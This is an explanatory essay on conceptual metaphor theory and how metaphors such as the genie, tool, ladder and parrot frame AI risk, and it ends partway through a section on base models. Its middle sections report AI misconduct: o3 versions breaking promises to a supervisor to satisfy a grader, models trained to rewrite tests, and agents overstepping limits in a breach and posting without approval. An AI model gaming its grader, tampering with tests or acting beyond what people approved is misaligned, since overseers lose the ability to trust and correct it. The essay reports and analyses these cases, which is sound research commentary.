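# Conceptual metaphor theory and the framing of AI risk

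## What is conceptual metaphor theory, and how well is it supported?

Conceptual metaphor theory holds that metaphor is a way of thinking as well as speaking. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set it out in their 1980 book *Metaphors We Live By*. According to the theory, people understand abstract things, such as time, ideas or the economy, by treating them as something more familiar and reasoning from what they know about it. If that is right, the choice of metaphor matters most for subjects that are new, hard to observe and in dispute, such as artificial intelligence (AI). Writers on AI risk, the possibility that AI systems will do serious harm or escape human control, have described the technology as a tool, a genie, a parrot, an alien and the prize in a race, and each description implies a different way things could go wrong.

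### How the theory works

Lakoff and Johnson's best-known example is ARGUMENT IS WAR. The capitals are their notation for a conceptual metaphor, a lasting pattern of understanding one kind of thing in terms of another. English speakers talk of attacking a claim, defending a position, shooting down an objection, and winning or losing an argument. War is the *source*, the familiar thing the metaphor draws on, and argument is the *target*, the thing it helps people understand. The *mapping* pairs parts of the two. It pairs opponents with armies, their opinions with the ground armies hold, objections with attacks, and concession with surrender. *Entailments* are conclusions about the target that people carry over from the source through the mapping. In a war one side's gain is the other's loss, so conceding a point looks like a defeat, even when the person who concedes has learned something.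 Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, a study of metaphor in AI policy, distinguishes conceptual metaphors from literary devices by their entailments, which bring over the source's logic along with its vocabulary.

A mapping is always partial. ARGUMENT IS WAR highlights the opposition between two speakers and hides their cooperation, even though people who argue give each other time and attention and often want the same answer. Lakoff and Johnson asked readers to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the partners aim to give a good performance. They thought outsiders might not recognise this as arguing.

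The same method works on a stock phrase from the AI debate. Suppose a politician warns that AI companies are on a dangerous path and calls for guardrails. Both expressions draw on travel. The companies correspond to the traveller, the series of increasingly capable systems to the road, the pace of development to speed, and disaster to a crash. But the two expressions refer to different parts of the journey. A guardrail stands at the edge of a road that people have good reason to use. It stops vehicles that stray, without slowing the traffic or changing where the road goes. In this metaphor, the danger lies off the road, in places the engineers already know, and the remedy is to let the traffic continue within limits, such as safety tests before release, filters on what a system will answer, and rules against particular misuses.

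On a dangerous path, the danger lies on the route itself or at its end, and a guardrail along the side doesn't help a driver whose road runs over a cliff. The remedies are to slow down, stop, turn back or go another way, which in policy terms means a pause, a ban on some kinds of system, or a different line of research. The politician has therefore named one kind of problem and the remedy for another, and listeners may well miss the mismatch because both expressions come from the same source. A journey also has one traveller who steers, so neither expression has an obvious place for several competing companies or for a vehicle with aims of its own.

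### A modest claim, a strong claim and three objections

An analysis like this one shows what a metaphor suggests to the analyst, but not that anyone's opinion depends on the metaphor. Lakoff and Johnson made two claims together, and it helps to separate them here.

The modest claim is that metaphors can guide inference. For example, someone who keeps hearing about AI "guardrails" will think of limiting AI sooner than of halting it. The strong claim is that abstract thought is itself metaphorical and ultimately grounded in bodily experience. On this view, people say that prices rise because they understand quantity through their experience, from infancy, of seeing the level go up as someone adds to a pile or fills a glass. The modest claim could be true even if the strong one is false, because a person might have a perfectly literal idea of crime, or of AI, and still be influenced by a metaphor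 when reasoning about it.

The modest claim requires only ordinary psychology. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe how readers build a mental model of a situation and fill its gaps from memory. If Isabel sends back a burger at a restaurant, readers assume there is a menu, a server and a bill, but they assume none of these if she does so at a friend's barbecue. A metaphor can fill gaps in the same way. For example, a battle includes the possibility of surrender, and in an experiment by Hauser and Schwarz cited in the review, people who read about cancer as a battle became more fatalistic than people who read about it as a journey.

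The oldest objection to the theory is that it is circular. Lakoff and Johnson inferred patterns of thought from patterns of speech, then offered the speech as evidence of the thought. Yet people use many phrases without knowing their source. The psychologist Steven Pinker's example is "come to a head", which few speakers connect with a pimple. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, also observe that claims about metaphor in thought rest largely on the analysis of language. The only good reply is to run experiments that change the words, hold the facts fixed and measure something other than speech habits. Psychologists have run such experiments, but the results bear on the modest claim and hardly at all on the strong one.

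Critics also complain that identifying a conceptual metaphor is subjective. People defend positions in chess and football as well as in war, so it is unclear why defending a position in an argument should count as evidence for ARGUMENT IS WAR in particular. Linguists have responded with explicit procedures. In one, the analyst looks up a word in a dictionary and counts it as metaphorical if it has a more basic meaning that differs from its meaning in context. This makes counts of metaphorical words fairly reliable, but it doesn't establish which larger pattern a word belongs to. Stone tries to standardise that second step by sorting 685 metaphors from an existing database into common themes and checking them against 82 published studies, which yields 49 types. A shared list makes studies easier to compare, though separating the types still required judgement.

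The third objection concerns culture. Among the critics Stone lists, Kövecses, Idström and Piirainen say that Lakoff and Johnson's catalogue of metaphors is biased towards Western, English-speaking cultures, and Goatly thinks that it overstates what is universal. Defenders reply that the process of mapping is common to all people while particular mappings vary. This is reasonable, but the more the mappings vary with culture, the less the human body explains them.

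### The beast and the virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were identical. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and more jails, and reform, such as better schools and a search for root causes. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers in the beast group and 56% in the virus group.

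Four online experiments followed. In the first, the versions differed by only one word, and the gap among 253 people was almost the same, at 71% against 54%. In the second, the psychologists took the metaphor out of the report and instead asked readers beforehand for a synonym of "beast" or "virus". The gap disappeared (64% against 65%), so having the word in mind was not enough. In the third, they asked people to choose one of four topics to investigate further. Among readers of the beast version, 33 of 83 chose police or prisons, compared with 21 of 95 among readers of the virus version. In the fourth, the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, and this difference disappeared too. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising what people read after it.

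That reading is plausible, but it is not the only one. Flusberg and colleagues, who include Thibodeau, note that people also draw conclusions about a speaker from the speaker's choice of words. Readers may have taken "beast" as a sign that the writer of the report wanted a crackdown, and gone along with it. The synonym test does not rule this out, because in that test the writer never used the word "beast".

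People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, had them rank policies from a list. Over three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read "beast" put an enforcement policy first, against 31% of those who read "virus". In two of the experiments, the psychologists also asked people to recall the word. About half could not, and their choices agreed with the metaphor about as often (56%) as the choices of those who could (54%). Both percentages are only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, though it is striking that people who forgot the word were no less likely to agree with the metaphor.

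Steen and colleagues objected that no group had read a version without a metaphor, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced opinion. Other phrases in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", might also have reinforced the metaphor. In four experiments, they added a version that called crime a "problem" and tested each version with and without the supporting phrases. In the first two, they also asked for people's preferences before showing them the report. One experiment was in Dutch, with 253 people, and three were in English, with 259, 252 and 1,026.

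The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments. On a scale from 0 (two reform policies preferred) to 2 (two enforcement policies), the averages in the largest experiment were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Reading about crime at all shifted preferences toward enforcement, raising the average from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. The researchers acknowledged that the three smaller experiments had little chance of detecting a small effect, which is why they ran the fourth.

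Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied a year later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, pointing out that only 350 of the 1,026 people had read the original text with one of the two metaphors. Their main argument concerned one listed policy, neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Raters in 2011 had placed it slightly on the enforcement side, at 59 on a 100-point scale, but new raters in 2014 placed it at 37, on the reform side. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled the 350 people with 526 of their own and scored the answers both ways. Virus readers favoured enforcement more under the old scoring, the opposite of the predicted effect, but the new scoring matched the prediction, with 34.0% of answers favouring enforcement among beast readers and 29.6% among virus readers.

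A result that reverses when one answer is reclassified is weak evidence, even when the new classification has independent support. The 4.4-point gap reached statistical significance only in a model that controlled for traits such as age, sex and party. On the raw counts (144 of 423 people against 134 of 453), chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Readers of the virus version chose neighbourhood watch more often, by 32% to 20%, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But welfare and job creation, clearly a reform policy, was somewhat more popular with readers of the beast version, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

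The better evidence in the reply is a new experiment that dropped the disputed policy. When 521 people had to choose between street patrols and school reform, 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected that "problem" is not a neutral control, because people rate it as much milder than either metaphor. They are right, so nobody knows which of the two metaphors changes people's choices. But the objection does not explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between the beast and virus metaphors.

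A German replication did little to settle the matter. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) asked 115 students and graduates the original open question and reported a successful replication. But the effect was significant only when they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally and used a one-sided test. It was not significant with the original scoring. About two thirds of the clear answers favoured reform, whereas about two thirds had favoured enforcement in the first American experiment. This difference between the German and American samples, whatever its cause, was larger than the effect of the metaphor.

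The experiments suggest that one word can probably shift answers about crime by a few percentage points, but that the first estimates of 17 or 18 points were probably not typical. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the effect as larger than the existing gap between Democrats and Republicans. In 2015, however, they reported an effect of 5 to 7 points and a political gap of 10 to 20.

Results from other political topics are similar. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They included the four experiments by Steen and colleagues but left out the 2011 crime experiments, which had no version without a metaphor. On average, metaphorical messages moved people by 0.11 standard deviations compared with non-metaphorical ones, enough to take a person from the middle of a group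 to about the 54th percentile. The effect was larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and there was no reliable effect on intentions. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, so the true average may be a little lower. An earlier meta-analysis, Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), also found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.07 with attitude change. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a single new metaphor for a familiar subject came early in the message.

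Brugman and colleagues divided their studies into two groups. The effect was only 0.04 in studies where the metaphor lay in the choice of words, and 0.22 in those where the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, such as news coverage that treats an election as a contest of tactics. Some of the larger effect may come from information rather than metaphor, because a story about campaign tactics also differs in content from a story about policy. The studies of word choice are therefore closer to a clean test of metaphor.

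### Lakoff's theory of political framing

Lakoff had applied the theory to politics well before the crime experiments. In *Moral Politics* (1996) he argued that Americans think of the nation as a family, with the government as parent and citizens as children. In his account, conservatives picture a strict father who teaches self-discipline and keeps order, while liberals picture a nurturing parent who cares for those in need. The two models are meant to explain why opinions on matters as different as taxes and prisons go together.

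Evidence for the models depends heavily on how researchers look for them. Brugman and colleagues describe a study of speeches by George W. Bush and Barack Obama. When the researchers counted metaphorical words, the two presidents used the nurturing-parent model about equally. When they counted ideas, such as helping one another, Obama used it more, so the theory's central contrast appeared only with the second method.

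Lakoff's later book *Don't Think of an Elephant!* (2004) turned the theory into advice about *frames*, which are ways of presenting an issue that make some causes, values and remedies stand out over others. A frame need not be a metaphor. For example, a newspaper can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, and readers of the first version tolerate the rally more. Telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, and Lakoff argues that rejecting a frame has the same effect, because speakers have to use its words and so bring it to mind. His standard example is "tax relief". The phrase implies that taxes are an affliction and that whoever cuts them is a rescuer, so opponents who argue against "tax relief" have already accepted the premise. Lakoff advised speakers to avoid the other side's words and speak from their own frame, and campaigners,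 including some who work on AI, have taken up advice of this sort.

The crime experiments do not test this rule, since no version of the report denied that crime was a beast. An exchange quoted by Flusberg and colleagues suggests that the rule is too strict. In 2020 *The Economist* wrote on Twitter that Americans liked their postal service despite its billions in losses. A reader replied that the post is a service, so it costs money rather than losing it, and that nobody speaks of the army's losses. The reader thus rejected the original frame and supplied another. The reply received about 162,000 likes, compared with 3,900 for the original tweet. Likes are a poor measure of persuasion, but denying the frame evidently did not prevent the reply from becoming popular.

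Pinker has been the most prominent critic of this programme, in a 2006 review in *The New Republic* and in his book *The Stuff of Thought* (2007). He accepts that metaphors are everywhere in language and can help people think, but he denies that people are confined to them. In his view, people notice where a metaphor fails, argue about it and joke with it, and to do so they must have some understanding of the subject that does not come from the metaphor. When Lakoff proposed that progressives describe taxes as membership fees, Pinker answered that a club stops serving members who do not pay, whereas the state imprisons people who do not pay their taxes, and that voters can see the difference. Lakoff replied that Pinker was defending an outdated picture of reason as conscious and literal.

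Pinker has the better argument about the strong claim, and one of the crime experiments gives him some support. Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 226 people that one official in Addison called crime a beast and another called it a virus, then asked which policy each official would favour. 87% picked enforcement for the official who said beast, and 60% picked reform for the one who said virus, so most people could work out which policy each metaphor suggested when they saw both. The modest claim still holds, because people seldom see two metaphors side by side. When 415 other people read only one version of the report and had to identify the part that had influenced them most, 11 chose the metaphor.

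## What do the genie, the tool and the intelligence ladder assume about advanced AI?

The crime experiments changed a word or two in a short report, but writers on AI risk can base a whole argument about how advanced AI would behave on a story about a genie or a drawing of a ladder. Readers can test such an argument by restating it in literal terms and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

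### Wishes

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared automatic machines with the magic of folk tales. Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in living things and machines. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Magic in these stories carries out requests literally, and Wiener expected machines to do the same. His own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

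Without the magic, Wiener's argument has two conditions. The objective must leave out something people want, and the machine must act too fast, or too irrevocably, for them to step in. Later versions of the story tend to drop the second condition, but it matters because an apprentice who knows the word for "stop" can end the flooding before it does much damage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), focused on what the wish leaves out. His 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the pump to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He wants her alive, unhurt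 and not terrified, and he would rather not lose the family dog. Any of these preferences could matter, so Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The story depends on the fact that the pump does not favor ordinary rescues over bizarre ones. A fire crew given the same vague request would carry the woman down the stairs. The literal claim is therefore that when a powerful system searches a very wide range of plans for the one that scores best on an incomplete objective, it will often find one that is terrible in some respect the objective omits.

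Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same argument with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) also makes the argument without the myth, saying that if a system optimises a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values.

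Suppose a reservoir holds ten units of water, and people value both the crops it irrigates and the fish in the river below. They ask a system to maximise irrigation. Every unit left in the river lowers the score by one, so the highest-scoring plan sends all ten units to the fields and leaves none for the fish.

How much harm the incomplete objective does depends on what people want. Suppose their satisfaction equals the units for crops multiplied by the units for fish, so it is zero if either gets nothing. If the farms start with two units, satisfaction is 2 × 8 = 16. It rises to 25 as the system brings the farms up to five units, so the system looks successful at that point. Satisfaction falls back to 16 at eight units and to zero at ten. But if people would gladly swap a unit of one for a unit of the other, their satisfaction is the sum, which is ten under every plan, and the incomplete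 objective does no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a system optimises only some of the things a person values, under a limit that forces trade-offs. If the system settles on a final state, every valued thing left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible level. They note that this need not be a bad result, as the case of the sum shows. Roughly, the loss can become arbitrarily large if the neglected thing can fall far enough and no gain elsewhere makes up for it. Their example is a content feed whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the system optimises, total value eventually falls below where it began.

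In the same model, however, a person who can revise the objective at regular intervals does benefit from the system, which is again Wiener's second condition. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, observes that the third wish in genie stories always undoes the first two. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat people's choices and commands as evidence of it. Under suitable assumptions, such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

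Retellings still tend to feature a machine that takes a request too literally. The journalist Tanit Koch reports Russell's example of a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which might give everyone tumours to run trials in parallel. Language models do not treat requests this way, and Barnett (2023) raised this as an objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, generally did what its users meant and could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett inferred that one part of the problem, specifying what people value, was proving easier than MIRI had expected. He pointed to a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares showed Mickey Mouse's broom causing a flood and called it "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI.

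Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* had already given a reply from MIRI's side. It held that a capable AI would understand what its makers meant but would not necessarily pursue it. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky added that his own essay had always been about the complexity of what makers must get a superintelligence to want, not about what it could understand. But Barnett had granted from the start that MIRI expected AI to understand human values. He argued that people can now ask a model to judge outcomes and read its answers, and that models not only understand intended instructions but also carry them out.

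The remaining disagreement is partly about an empirical question, which is whether a model that understands what people want will still do it when something else earns a higher score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs, often with an automatic grader. A model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the test had to separate the two. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership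 wants honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed little. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a vivid example, the late model writes that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then writes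 that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, and breaks the promise.

This is good evidence for the reply to Barnett, since the model could state what its developers wanted but did something else. It does not refute what he said about finished assistants, because these versions had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied only one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and that their method assumes the documents changed nothing except the model's beliefs.

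But the results don't fit the genie very well either. A genie has one master and obeys the words of the wish, whereas these models followed a grader against the instructions people gave them. They took the training score literally, rather than the user's request. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, trained two models on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to rewrite the tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. (For the other, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2.) Wiener's argument therefore still applies if the grader is "the purpose put into the machine", but it still depends on his condition that people fail to notice in time.

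Demon imagery adds malice to the genie story. In 2014 Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared its developers to the man in the story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will work. The wish argument doesn't depend on malice, and Russell stresses that people put in the fixed objectives that worry him. God imagery adds worship, as in the church devoted to a godhead based on AI with which the engineer Anthony Levandowski made news in 2017. Apocalyptic language adds certainty of doom, as in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in *The Myth of AI* (2014) that such beliefs work like a religion. In his view they flatter a technical elite, distract from present harms and hide the people whose work the systems depend on, such as the translators whose texts train translation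 software. A resemblance to religion doesn't make a prediction false, but it is a reason to ask for the argument without the imagery. People also use religious imagery against those who warn about AI. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, which *The Washington Post* reported from recordings, the investor Peter Thiel described a modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

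### Tool or agent

Calling AI a "tool" is reassuring because it suggests that AI, like a hammer, has no goals, so any harm comes from the person using it, who can put it down. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defined the idea more precisely in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that became MIRI. He defined an agent as a system that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but only reports the result to a person in a readable form, with the likely consequences and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which proposes a route but does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought that MIRI's arguments assumed AI would be an agent and had neglected this safer possibility.

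The literal claim behind the tool metaphor is that a system cannot do much harm by itself if a person has to approve each action. How well this protects people depends on whether the person understands what they are approving. In his reply the same year, Yudkowsky argued that Google Maps is a misleading model because anyone can check a route in a few seconds, while a plan for curing a disease might have more consequences than anyone could read. The system would have to select which consequences to mention, and to do that well it would need to know what people care about, so on this view tool AI does not solve the problem of wishes.

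The writer Gwern Branwen thought that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that people are slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its system act will outcompete one that waits for human approval. It also argues that a system that chooses its own experiments, data and computations will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

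The wide use of agents in 2026 supports Branwen's economic argument. Companies that had sold chatbots now sell systems that edit files, run programs and work for hours without supervision. The same model often serves as both chatbot and agent, depending on the software around it and the permissions its users grant. Karnofsky's definition of a tool is therefore still useful, but it describes how a person uses a model better than it describes a kind of model. Yudkowsky's worry about inspection now applies to everyday work, since a programmer who approves thousands of lines of code without reading them is not really using the model as a tool.

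Agents also weaken the comparison with a hammer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that some agents will pursue their own objectives and will bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. According to TNW's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, his example was a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face involving OpenAI's own agents, which declined to manipulate people but overstepped other limits. In a separate incident, agents spent two months posting on a German wiki. All this can be described without attributing desires to software. The agents did things that nobody had approved, and approval was the only protection Karnofsky's tool offered.

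Some researchers want to build tools deliberately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals in the world. It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. Branwen's objection applies here, since firms that profit from agents have little reason to switch. The proposal partly allows for this, because the system could also estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. This role seems more realistic now that agents are in wide use, but it requires a predictor good enough to judge a capable agent's plans. It is unclear whether training can produce such a predictor without also making it an agent.

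Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a calmer conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades because organisations adapt slowly. Wide use of agents doesn't by itself refute this, because people can adopt a product quickly and reorganise their work around it slowly. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think institutions have to keep it that way by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They could also reasonably treat the Hugging Face breach as a failure of ordinary security that ordinary measures can fix. Their view depends on whether such controls hold when the system is better at defeating them than the defenders are at maintaining them. Pachocki's remark that models are becoming superhuman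 at breaking in and out of computer systems suggests that they may not, at least without much stronger defences.

### The ladder

"Superhuman" belongs to another metaphor, which treats intelligence as height and places minds on the rungs of a ladder. Yudkowsky used a version of it in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He redrew the line people tend to picture, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, so that a mouse and a chimpanzee sit far to the left, the idiot and Einstein almost touch, and a long empty stretch lies beyond them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar drawing in *Superintelligence* (2014). The drawing implies that AI will spend a long time below human level and then pass the whole human range very quickly, perhaps before anyone reacts.

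In literal terms, the argument is that differences between people are tiny compared with the differences between possible minds, and that progress does not slow down at human level. The second claim is plausible, since nothing about the human brain marks a natural limit for machines. The first doesn't settle how long machines take to cross the range of human ability, and in chess they took decades. Wiener reported in 1960 that machines played "a fair amateur game", and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. Even if Wiener overrated the machines of his day, the human range in chess was not narrow. Progress in other skills has been much faster, so the drawing may fit some of them, but it doesn't show which.

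Other critics reject the idea that intelligence lies along a single line. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, which different minds combine in different proportions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the Santa Fe Institute computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described a related fallacy, the assumption that success at a narrow task is a step along a continuum towards general intelligence. She illustrated it with an old joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.

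Mitchell's warning applies best to systems built for a single task, but by 2026 one model could do many kinds of work. Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but this does not justify the reassurance he drew from it. Russell agrees that a single scale is "completely inapplicable" to AI, because a search engine remembers well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He does not expect a single moment when AI exceeds human intelligence. Yet he keeps his whole argument about risk, which requires only that a system be capable enough in the areas that matter to pursue a wrong objective against human resistance. Those areas might include hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and the system could still be bad at much else.

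Dropping the ladder metaphor therefore undermines the forecast that AI will pass human level in a single sudden step, but it doesn't remove the risk. Uneven ability can help safety, since a system that is excellent at hacking and poor at planning may be easy to contain because defenders can exploit its weaknesses. But people who wait for a general "human level" as their warning may find that a dangerous skill arrived earlier.

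A proposal from OpenAI has made this a practical question. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

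perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

A single number is useful because rivals can compare it more easily than a list of twenty skills, each of which they could dispute. It doesn't have to capture intelligence, only to rise and fall with the abilities that make AI dangerous. But it is awkward for comparing AI with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models predicted text better than people did, so on this scale AI passed human level years before any model could do most office work.

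Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they do as agents if later training teaches only one to use software and persist with long tasks.

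Kaplan also objected that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's abilities without improving its predictions of text. That would matter for the problem of wishes too, because Højmark and colleagues saw o3 increasingly side with its grader during reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from one run, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. But a limit that treats ability as one quantity could let the dangerous abilities keep growing while making it less certain whose wishes a model follows.

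## Is a language model more like a parrot, an alien or an actor?

When we say a model "follows" someone's wishes, we use a verb that belongs to people. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised this habit in 1976 and called the borrowed words *wishful mnemonics*. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and he may fool himself as well as others. McDermott advised such a programmer to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

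In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell collected newer cases. IBM advertised that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages", and the lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, said that during one match it "thought it would win" only towards the end. Tests can also have wishful names, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs outscored people on this and similar tests, headlines reported that machines had beaten humans at understanding language. The tests covered only a small part of that skill, and programs could exploit statistical shortcuts in them. In *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), Mitchell also objected to treating a model as an individual mind, for instance by giving it IQ and personality tests written for humans.

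McDermott's rule allows a program to earn its name, so a word can be wishful when a researcher first uses it and fairly accurate a few years later. In 2021, Mitchell reasonably doubted the word "learning" because machines often could not use what they had learned in new contexts. Models have improved a great deal since, and in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* Mitchell credits them with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

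Other critics want to drop most of these words whatever the machines achieve. Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and the linguist Emily Bender argue for this in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026). A shorter essay by Bender and Inie, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), describes several kinds of misleading wording. Some words attribute thought to the system ("recognise", "reasoning", even "ignore"), and others present it as a communicator ("told", "lied"). Sentences such as "ChatGPT helps the students" make it the one who acts, which hides the people who built it and use it. Bender and Inie suggest saying what a model is "good for" instead of "good at".

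The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the best defence of mental words. To take his *intentional stance* is to treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to protect its queen will anticipate its moves far better than someone who traces its circuits. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept such descriptions but treat whether the system understands or feels anything as a separate question. This seems right, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 show why the as-if words are worth keeping, since saying that the model "expects the grader to reward a finished task" is a short and accurate way to predict when it would break its promise.

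"Good for" is also a poor phrase for discussing risk, because it assumes a user with a purpose. Nobody was using OpenAI's agents to post on that German wiki, so a list of what people use agents for would have left out those posts. Bender and Inie are right that sentences about an AI's behaviour can hide who is responsible, but a writer can fix this by naming the company too. The replacement terms aren't neutral either. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, chose to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" to remind people that companies sell them for profit.

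Technical definitions do not settle the matter either. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coined the word *glosslighting* for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from its ordinary associations. One of their examples is a well-known paper by Wei and colleagues on "chain of thought", the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning". Readers can check for glosslighting by asking whether a claim still impresses them when they read the word only in its narrow sense. The same check works on dismissive words such as "parrot", though it requires some knowledge of how a language model is made.

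### From text prediction to chatbot

Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a huge body of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of words, the network has become a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training text.

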